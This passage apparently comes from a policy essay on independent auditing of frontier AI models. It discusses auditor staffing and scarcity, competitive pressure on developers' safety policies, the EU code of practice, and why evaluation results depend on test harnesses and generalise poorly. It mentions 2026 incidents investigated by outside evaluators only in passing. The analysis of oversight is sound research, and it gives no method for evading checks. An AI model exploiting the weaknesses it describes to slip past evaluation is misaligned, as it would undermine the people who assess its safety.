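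A public evaluator with legal rights of access doesn't need the developer to invite it back, but it may lack the staff to use those rights. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. Brundage and colleagues favour a private market partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and act quickly enough. Public auditors can also face pressure from politicians who want the industry to grow, so having someone other than the developer pay the auditor does not guarantee a strict standard.

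### Explanations other than renegotiation

Audits may be shallow simply because thorough ones take too much work. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. According to Mother Jones, they warned that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it lengthened the interval between its evaluations in 2024, saying that a three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. If that was right, evaluating less often was efficient tapering.

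Qualified auditors are also scarce. CNBC describes a handful of small organisations, most of them non-profits, without stable funding. METR helped investigate OpenAI's incident and then took on Anthropic's. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers that sign should use independent evaluators for the most serious risks, but they may go without if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The standard therefore depends on the supply of auditors, and could rise as that supply grows even if the rules don't change.

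Competition is the best-supported explanation in the documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both name it as a reason to loosen their requirements. However, a company that wanted to loosen them for profit could give the same reason. During the incidents of 2026, both companies paused some of their work when the danger became public, even though they still faced competition. Competitive pressure may therefore weaken promises about hypothetical risks more than it weakens the response to an embarrassing failure.

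Another possibility is that the tests have become too uninformative to support a firm pass mark. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations says that a score also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from mistakes. Two evaluators using different harnesses can therefore reach different results for the same model.

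An evaluator has little reason to insist on a test that barely separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Consistent with this, Anthropic has replaced precise requirements with general arguments for safety. In 2024 it said that the science of evaluation was too immature to fix an exact safety margin, and in 2026 that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A general argument can use more evidence than a pass mark, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the required argument has become weaker.

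These explanations would fit much of the record even if nobody could renegotiate. More specific evidence of renegotiation would be a signed agreement that both sides later weakened, and none of the changes described here took that form. Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own policies, New York City left its rule unchanged, and the pledge of employee-like access was narrowed before anyone had signed a contract. If Transluce and OpenAI sign a second agreement in 2027, it can be compared directly with the first, provided that both sets of terms are public.
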